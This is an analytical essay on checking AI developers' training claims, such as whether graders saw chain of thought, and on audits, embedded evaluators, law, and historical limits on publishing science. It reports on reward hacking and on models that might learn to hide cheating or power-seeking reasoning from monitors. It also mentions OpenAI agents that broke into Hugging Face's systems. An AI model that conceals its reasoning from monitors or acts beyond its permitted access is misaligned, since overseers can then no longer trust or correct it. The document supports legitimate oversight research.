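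Even a model's behaviour is hard to establish fully through testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. A good result also doesn't show why the model behaved well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right and would have passed any test that left the coin there.

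Process claims are about the past, and a finished model contains no reliable record of how its developer trained it.

### What OpenAI's graders see

In September 2026, OpenAI said that automated graders, the language models that score a model's attempts, do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning (RL). That month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Statements about graders could therefore become part of the formal argument for continuing a run.

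The rule against grading a model's chain of thought during training protects one of the best ways of catching a model that cheats. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to watch a more advanced model for reward hacking in coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. If training penalizes attempts whose chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

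OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI has released test data and code so that others can measure it, although some of the tests rely on private data. The scores can't confirm or refute a developer's statement that no grader saw the chain of thought during training. A model could score well even if a grader did see it, because this might not have changed anything the tests measure. A model could also score badly when the statement is true, since UK AISI found that a penalty for drifting from the original model can make reasoning less honest even when no grader reads it.

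### When developers found they were wrong

Anthropic has reported exposing chains of thought to the reward in several models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid this. A technical error exposed fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Another error, which went unnoticed for a long time, exposed about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood's post, Anthropic traced a fault to three parts of its environment mix: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of STEM environments.

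In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect this kind of exposure, run it on past training, and found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the RL for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account of what followed. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the scores that the affected graders gave, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found monitorability unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

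Redwood concluded that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It illustrated the remaining concern with a hypothetical case. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of those and got a lower reward each time, this would have affected about 15 attempts in every million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error). The model might then have learned to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same.

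Whether so little pressure could have that effect depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the whole run used ten trillion tokens, in which case the hypothetical would involve about 150 million. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood found the account reasonable for a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects OpenAI of presenting evidence selectively.

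These cases suggest that honest mistakes are at least as big a problem as lying. Large developers have many teams building environments, and any of them can pass the wrong text to a grader. OpenAI's detection system gives its September statement a better basis than it would otherwise have had, but outsiders still have only OpenAI's word for how well that system works.

### What the logs could show

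An auditor with complete training logs could check the statement fairly cheaply, by drawing attempts at random and reading exactly what the grader received. If a share *p* of attempts exposed the chain of thought, the chance that *n* random attempts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Fault | Share of attempts | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
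|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's larger error | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| OpenAI's, in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's smaller error | At most 0.01% | At most 1% | At least 30,000 |

Redwood Research also thought that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught the 8 per cent error by reading 100 samples. It estimated that noticing the problem should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks.

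Nobody would read 30,000 samples, so finding rare faults requires a program. Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in a stored attempt and running the scorer again. If the score changed by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning would be affecting the reward. This test can miss a grader that receives the reasoning but whose scores rarely depend on it, which seems to have been the case with OpenAI's graders. Searching the grader's input for text from the chain of thought would be more reliable. A fault in an environment's code affects every attempt in that environment, so checking each environment once would find most faults of this kind, however rarely the environment was used.

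Re-running the training is the best way to learn whether a fault mattered, but it is far more expensive than checking the logs, and one re-run may not reveal a small effect. The logs can show only whether the grader saw the reasoning. Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on graders, because a model can also pick up unreliable reasoning from earlier models' outputs or from training on its final answers alone.

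### Tying the records to the model

An auditor also needs to know that the logs are complete and belong to the model in question. Researchers have proposed several technical ways to check this.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access. A black-box auditor can only send a model inputs and read the outputs. A white-box auditor can also examine the weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results. White-box access allows stronger attacks, so it is most useful for checking claims about behaviour, and it can provide some evidence about causes. It can occasionally disprove a claim about how a model was trained. Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen had trained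 on test questions by getting the model to complete them. But a model that fails to complete a text may still have trained on it, and examining the weights wouldn't reveal what a grader received.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's training records, called proof of training data. The developer keeps the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. It also commits to a random seed in advance, so that it can't later choose a convenient one. A model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and the verifier looks for this pattern in the checkpoints. If the developer later swapped in different data, the pattern would not appear in the right places. The verifier can also re-run the training between two neighbouring checkpoints and compare the result with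 the stored weights, allowing for small differences between chips.

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The scheme is also better at detecting large substitutions than small secret additions, and a small addition can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

Re-running a sample of segments from a training run costs much less than repeating the whole run. If an auditor divided the $2.75 million run for the larger Olmo 3 model into 1,000 equal segments, re-running 20 would cost about $55,000. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, the auditor would have about a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one. A 95 per cent chance would require re-running 59 segments, at a cost of about $160,000. The auditor would also need similar chips and access to the weights and data, which developers most want to protect.

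Reinforcement learning is harder to re-run because the model generates its own training data during training. Small differences between chips can change one token and then everything after it. An auditor could avoid this problem by working from stored attempts. The auditor would first run the grader on them again without the chain of thought, then repeat the parameter updates with the stored rewards. If both results closely matched the records, the developer would have had to forge a lot of data to make a false statement look true. This method would need a lot of storage and would work only if the developer had kept the records from the start.

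In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular program, run on data it had committed to, produced a particular set of weights, without revealing the data to anyone. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system for *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). For an image model with 10 million parameters, proving one update on a batch of 16 images took about 15 minutes, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. The larger Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many parameters and processes far more data in each update, so even a thousandfold speed-up would not make the method practical for it.

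Proving that a model produced a particular answer is easier. A 2024 system called zkLLM could do this in under 15 minutes for models with 13 billion parameters. Such proofs could confirm that customers are using the model that the auditors examined, but somebody would still have to read the scoring code to check that it does what the developer claims.

For now, sampling logs and re-running short segments are the realistic options, and both require the developer to let someone in.

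### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access to their internal systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer, and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, including "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation but does not set out how it should work.

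The two companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies were worried about trade secrets and about staff carrying information to rivals. Both still wanted strict editorial control on October 5, the people said, but one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

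Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, was still working out access and reporting terms with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

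OpenAI's earlier arrangements had been stricter. The nonprofit METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

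METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July. They stood by their findings, but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator can therefore soften a report without being asked, so that it will be invited back.

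OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Terms vary between the four assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert control, and whether tests and monitoring would detect it | OpenAI must approve the staff it interviews |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
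| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Internal activity of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

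Apollo's publication terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the AI commentator Zvi, are better than those from the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

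Critics objected mostly to the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

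Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Zvi called the agreements worthwhile but well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In October METR had described what it would ideally want for testing unreleased models, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026): access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

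None of the four assessments is specifically about what graders see. Apollo's comes closest, because it will test a claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. OpenAI has promised Apollo relevant training data, selected checkpoints and records of interventions in training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a longer list, including source code, of what assessors in general may receive depending on their needs. Apollo could probably check the September statement easily if it can get the grader inputs and choose its own sample. The check would be worth much less if OpenAI chose the sample.

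### What the law requires

Developers must also disclose some of this by law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions. The act does not require them to undergo an outside audit or publish a training recipe. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes broadly similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

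California's act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This ban could cover a statement about graders if the developer relied on it to show that a model was safe. But the act exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an honest mistake like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic reported would probably not break the law.

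The EU's AI Act requires more documentation, most of it confidential. A company that provides a general-purpose model must record its training methods, main design choices and what it designed the model to optimise for, and give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content, like the one Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5. The Commission can evaluate the most capable models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the models, including their source code. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice under the act also calls for independent outside evaluation of these models, with some exceptions.

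OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company intends to comply with the California and EU rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

The EU's power to see source code is the closest thing now in force to a public right to check a claim about graders. It would not be enough by itself, because an auditor also needs logs from the training run, which the company may not have kept. A rule could require developers to keep grader inputs and checkpoints for a few years. The main expense would be storage, and developers would not have to disclose anything unless an authorised auditor asked to see these records.

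### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On November 22, 2026 OpenAI published some training measurements that frontier developers normally keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use these measurements to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is the average loss on text the model has not trained on:

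*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

*N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss *L* is better. If *L* uses natural logarithms, perplexity is the exponential of *L*, so a loss of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI reports that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at scores below 0.8, and that a model scoring about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open maths problems. Pachocki expects more unforeseen abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor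 models better.

The perplexity figures miss gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models much more capable without lowering their loss. Pachocki acknowledges this in a list of limitations that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite coming out almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. He also cautions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token would remove much of that problem.

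OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. An embedded assessor with the snapshot and the base models could repeat it quickly, but would find it harder to confirm that none of the code was in the training data. If some was, the loss would be lower and the model would look better than it was. The claim that the code was kept out is a process claim, with the same problems as the one about graders. Verification would matter much more if developers adopted Pachocki's limits, because a company close to a limit would gain by reporting a higher loss than the true one.

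Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but they don't reveal how to train a better model. Publishing results like these does a developer much less commercial harm than publishing its training methods.

### Can confidential audits replace publication?

For a claim about how a single closed model was trained, a good audit is better evidence than a published recipe. A recipe describes what the developer meant to do, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meant its graders to see the chain of thought in the models where technical faults exposed it. Only the records of the training run could have revealed the error. An auditor can examine those records without making the training method public, which gives people who favour restriction a strong reason to support audits. The auditor would have to choose the samples, know what was missing from the records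 and be free to publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly meets the last condition.

Checking a claim about what caused a model's behavior requires repeating the training as well as examining records. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant on its own initiative, and an auditor could ask a developer to do the same, but several re-runs of a frontier model would be very expensive. If the method is published, outsiders can run such experiments on small open models for much less money.

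Audits are a poor substitute for publication as a source of new knowledge. Assessors answer the questions in their agreements, and other researchers can't build on evidence they never see. When Redwood's staff reviewed a draft from OpenAI, they found that it left out crucial information, and OpenAI added answers to their most important questions before publishing. Because OpenAI published the result, people outside the arrangement could also read it and argue with it, which a confidential report would have prevented.

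When audits replace publication, developers spend staff time on them and take on some risk of leaks, while outside researchers lose access to the method altogether. Evaluators depend on the companies for access and have reason to fear losing it. A government that restricted publication and relied on audits would need to guarantee that access by law and fund at least some of the auditors itself.

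## What happened when other sciences restricted publication

Scientists and governments have restricted publication before, notably in nuclear physics, cryptography and influenza research. Some of these restrictions may have delayed rivals for years, while others failed within months. The results depended heavily on who else needed the knowledge and what equipment they needed to use it.

### Self-censorship in nuclear physics

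In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, there would be a chain reaction, which might be used to generate electricity or to make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

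Szilard and his friends proposed that authors keep sending papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan. Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia, thought publication was basic to scientific morality but reluctantly agreed to delay a paper he had already submitted.

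Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris refused to withhold its results, and that one refusal ended the agreement. The Columbia group gave up and let its own papers appear. In April 1939 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

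Accounts of the refusal differ. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, that Joliot apparently refused because an American letter had gone to a journal before all the Americans had joined. Weart finds several reasons. The French had seen a press report that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced the same discovery. They also disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who didn't. Better coordination might have saved the agreement if Smyth is right, but under Weart's explanation competition would probably have broken it anyway.

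In 1940, as Germany was overrunning France, American physicists tried again to restrict publication on fission. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates his proposal to April, Weart to about June. Journal editors sent papers on fission to Breit, who circulated them to the other members and told the editors whether to publish. The committee had no legal power, but editors and authors complied. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

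The most important result the physicists withheld was probably a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker gives secrecy less credit, arguing that German army officials learned that purer carbon would work but chose heavy water because of the cost.

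Another withheld paper, by Louis Turner of Princeton, described how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for a bomb. Weart calls the paper a possible "essential clue" for Germany. But the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a similar idea in a secret report that July, about two months after Turner. Two Berkeley physicists had published the first step of the process in June without noticing its connection to bombs. Smyth records that British scientists were also suggesting work on plutonium by December.

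The halt in publication also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

The physicists lost credit for their discoveries, at least for a while. Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra for not publishing, because they had not yet established their reputations. Breit promised to publish the papers later with their original dates. The *Physical Review* held the paper announcing plutonium's discovery until 1946, about five years after receiving it.

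Research on fission suffered much less, because most of the American physicists who needed the results soon joined the war effort, where they could see them. Smyth reports that the number of papers reaching the committee fell almost to zero for the same reason. A ban on publishing AI training methods would not spare alignment research in this way unless the government also brought outside alignment researchers into the projects that held the methods.

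### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary secrecy with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. Under the act's later wording, the category covered all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to produce energy, unless the government had declassified the data. Even a private citizen's work could be secret as soon as it existed. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government called this "classified at birth" and said it gave officials time to assess new information before it spread.

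The government tested the rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, stopped publication with a preliminary injunction. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also took a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. He cited French physicists in the 1930s who had left a basic idea out of their chain-reaction equation, an oversight nobody noticed for about a year.

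Warren also compared the mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. Supporters of restricting AI research use much the same reasoning, though it hardly applies to a paper with only a remote connection to a catastrophe.

The injunction lasted about six months. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. After another newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out the design, the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's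 article in November.

The case drew attention to the secret and created more secret documents. One of Warren's opinions was classified, so the magazine's defendants could not read it. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, government lawyers said that some of their confidential filings were more sensitive than the article.

In 1979, 26 years after the first American test, Warren counted five countries with hydrogen bombs. Since then only India and North Korea have publicly claimed to have tested one, although Morland's article has been available throughout. The effect of secrecy is hard to separate from that of the cost and scarcity of materials, but secrecy about the basic design can't have stopped most countries since 1979.

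Secrecy also harmed civilian research. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each classified their early work on fusion power. When they made it public in 1958, they found they had duplicated much of one another's work.

### Cryptography

Governments once had most of the expertise in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The RSA algorithm, published in 1978, made the idea practical. British government cryptographers had found the basic idea by 1970 and a version of RSA in 1973. Britain kept this secret until 1997, but the secrecy delayed public knowledge of RSA by only about five years.

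The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, worried that academics would publish methods that protected its targets or exposed its own techniques. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented, arguing against any restraint on research outside government.

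Voluntary review was much weaker in cryptography than it had been in nuclear physics in 1940. Researchers had no common wartime enemy, and banks and software companies wanted better encryption. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who worked at Xerox. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and posted it online.

Export law had more force, because the US government classed encryption software as a munition and sending it abroad without a licence could be a crime. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and source code for an encryption program, and the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is protected speech. Another academic, Peter Junger, challenged the rules because they kept him from teaching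 encryption software to foreign students.

By then Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP was already on the internet, and protesters were printing code in books and on T-shirts. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, and in 2000 it removed most restrictions on retail and open-source products.

The controls did little to keep the algorithms from determined users abroad, but they forced American companies to sell foreign customers products with weaker encryption. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules were relaxed, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak ciphers and that attackers could trick ordinary users' browsers into using them.

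In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a government cipher discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, later called differential cryptanalysis, and made theirs resistant to it. They kept the attack secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990, about 16 years later. Several ciphers that outsiders had designed in the meantime turned out to be vulnerable. The secrecy probably helped the NSA read other people's messages, but it also kept outside designers from testing their ciphers against the attack.

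This closely parallels alignment research. A lab that privately understood how some kind of training makes models deceptive could avoid the problem in its own models while everyone else kept using that training.

### Open or classified, with nothing in between

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American university research. They used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences attended by foreigners, according to Physics Today. Several professional societies protested.

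The Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, established that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government would have to classify the work. Agencies should decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant, and review projects periodically afterwards.

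The directive described Soviet acquisition of American technology as a serious threat, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed only a little to it. The directive also described scientific leadership as part of national security, and the free exchange of ideas as necessary to that leadership. Restricting universities would therefore have slowed American science while leaving the main routes for technology transfer open.

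Under the rule, most researchers also know before they start whether they can publish their results, which they would not know under the draft AI treaty. But agencies can still classify a project already under way, and other statutes can restrict unclassified results. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this a loophole.

NSDD-189 would give AI training methods only partial protection from publication restrictions. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary research. That definition would usually cover a federally funded university project on reward models, but not a company's secret training methods. As a presidential directive, it also could not stop Congress from banning publication by law.

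The policy is still in force. COGR, an association of research universities, reports that the Defense Department reaffirmed it in August 2025 and told staff to avoid publication reviews of fundamental research unless a law or regulation requires them. However, the National Academies have noted that a newer category, "controlled unclassified information", makes the distinction between open and classified work less clear. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the premise that openness is a strategic advantage is under pressure, mainly because of concern about China. AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) reports that a White House strategy in August 2026 increased restrictions on transferring know-how to China in AI and other fields. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, also can't fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with listed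 foreign institutions. That rule doesn't restrict the publication of results, but it makes some international projects harder to run.

### Two influenza papers

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, advised two research teams to publish the general conclusions of their papers on H5N1 bird flu but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The papers, from teams in Rotterdam and at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, covered how the virus might become able to spread between mammals. The board was trying to find a middle course between publishing research and classifying it.

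The board could not force anyone to comply. The government passed the board's advice on to the authors and the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Editors were willing to consider cuts if the government could get the full papers to the scientists and health officials who needed them, such as those monitoring wild viruses for dangerous changes.

Nobody found a workable way to share the withheld details with only selected recipients. Someone would have had to choose recipients in many countries and stop them from passing the details on. Export controls, which largely exempt published research, might have applied to the withheld details, and freedom-of-information laws might have required an agency holding the papers to release them on request. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that such a system could not be set up quickly, and favoured publishing both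 papers in full after a delay.

The board reversed its advice in March, after reviewing revised papers and hearing more about their risks and benefits. It backed the Wisconsin paper unanimously and the Rotterdam paper by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published the Wisconsin paper in May and *Science* published the Rotterdam paper in June, so the advice delayed the details by about six months at most. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing the Rotterdam paper, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

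The two teams lost some time and credit in the redaction dispute, but the field lost more from pauses in the research itself. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some similar research.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Knowledge | Who could use it | Scarce materials | Time to rediscovery | Did defenders need it? |
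|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Countries with large industries | Uranium and plutonium | Months to years | Few outside government |
| Cryptography | Anyone with a computer | None | About 5 to 16 years in two cases | Yes |
| The influenza studies | Trained virologists | Specialised laboratories | Two teams had similar results at about the same time | Yes |
| AI post-training methods | Many engineers | Few, if weights are public | About four months for o1's approach | Yes |
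| Methods for very large AI training runs | Large developers | Thousands of chips | Uncertain | Some |

Very large training runs most closely resemble nuclear weapons, because governments could control chips as they control uranium. But chips are much more widely used than uranium, and the amount of computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. Controlling chips would also reduce the need for secrecy, because the method for a very large run is of little use without enough chips.

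Nuclear secrecy also had a clearer boundary than the draft AI treaty would. Warren found the statutory definition of Restricted Data specific enough to enforce.

Most post-training methods are more like cryptography. People can use them with ordinary computers and public weights, companies want them for legitimate products, and defenders have to understand them to find their flaws. But the years-long delays in cryptography are a poor guide to how long an AI secret would last. Relatively few people outside government worked on ciphers in the 1970s, while thousands of researchers now work on AI training and can test many ideas within days.

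The influenza case is the closest precedent for a single dangerous AI paper, such as one describing an environment that trains models to attack computer networks. A small group could judge such a paper before publication, and most readers would not need the details. The board's attempt failed partly because it tried to invent a system for sharing such details after the influenza papers were written, and it might have had a better chance if the system had already existed.

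## Tiered access for credentialed researchers

Under tiered access, a developer or government gives different groups different amounts of withheld material, depending on who they are and why they want it. Whoever runs the scheme must decide whom to admit, what they may see, where they may use it, and what they may publish. In the influenza dispute, the biosecurity board recommended withholding details before anyone had worked out who should get them or on what terms.

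The decisions affect one another. A developer that keeps the material on its own computers can admit more people, because they can't easily leave with a copy. Strict limits on what researchers can publish also reduce leaks, but they give academics less reason to apply.

### Structured access and research access

Much of the current thinking goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which proposed that developers let people use an AI system through a controlled service without giving them enough information to rebuild or modify it. In an early example, customers used GPT-3 over the internet, while OpenAI kept the weights, set the rules and could cut off anyone who broke them.

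Shevlane preferred this to releasing selected information. He argued that people who get part of the know-how behind a technology learn either too little to use it or enough to use it however they like. They can also pass on what they learn, and nobody can take it back. Microsoft researchers, for example, released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The omission stopped only people who couldn't find substitute code online.

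Shevlane's argument is a problem for tiered access to training methods, because a method is know-how. A developer can use a secret method for a customer, for example by fine-tuning a model on the customer's data, but the customer learns little about how the method works. Shevlane wrote mainly about finished models, though he thought the same principles could extend to training software and hardware.

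He suggested two arrangements for researchers. Approved researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share details that would help someone reproduce the model. Alternatively, a researcher could upload an analysis program, and the developer would run it and return the results.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers and reviewed published papers to find out what access safety researchers need. Some interviewees had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable models. The alignment papers in the review all used open-source or private models rather than a developer's API (the interface that lets outside programs use a model), perhaps because alignment research depends so heavily on fine-tuning.

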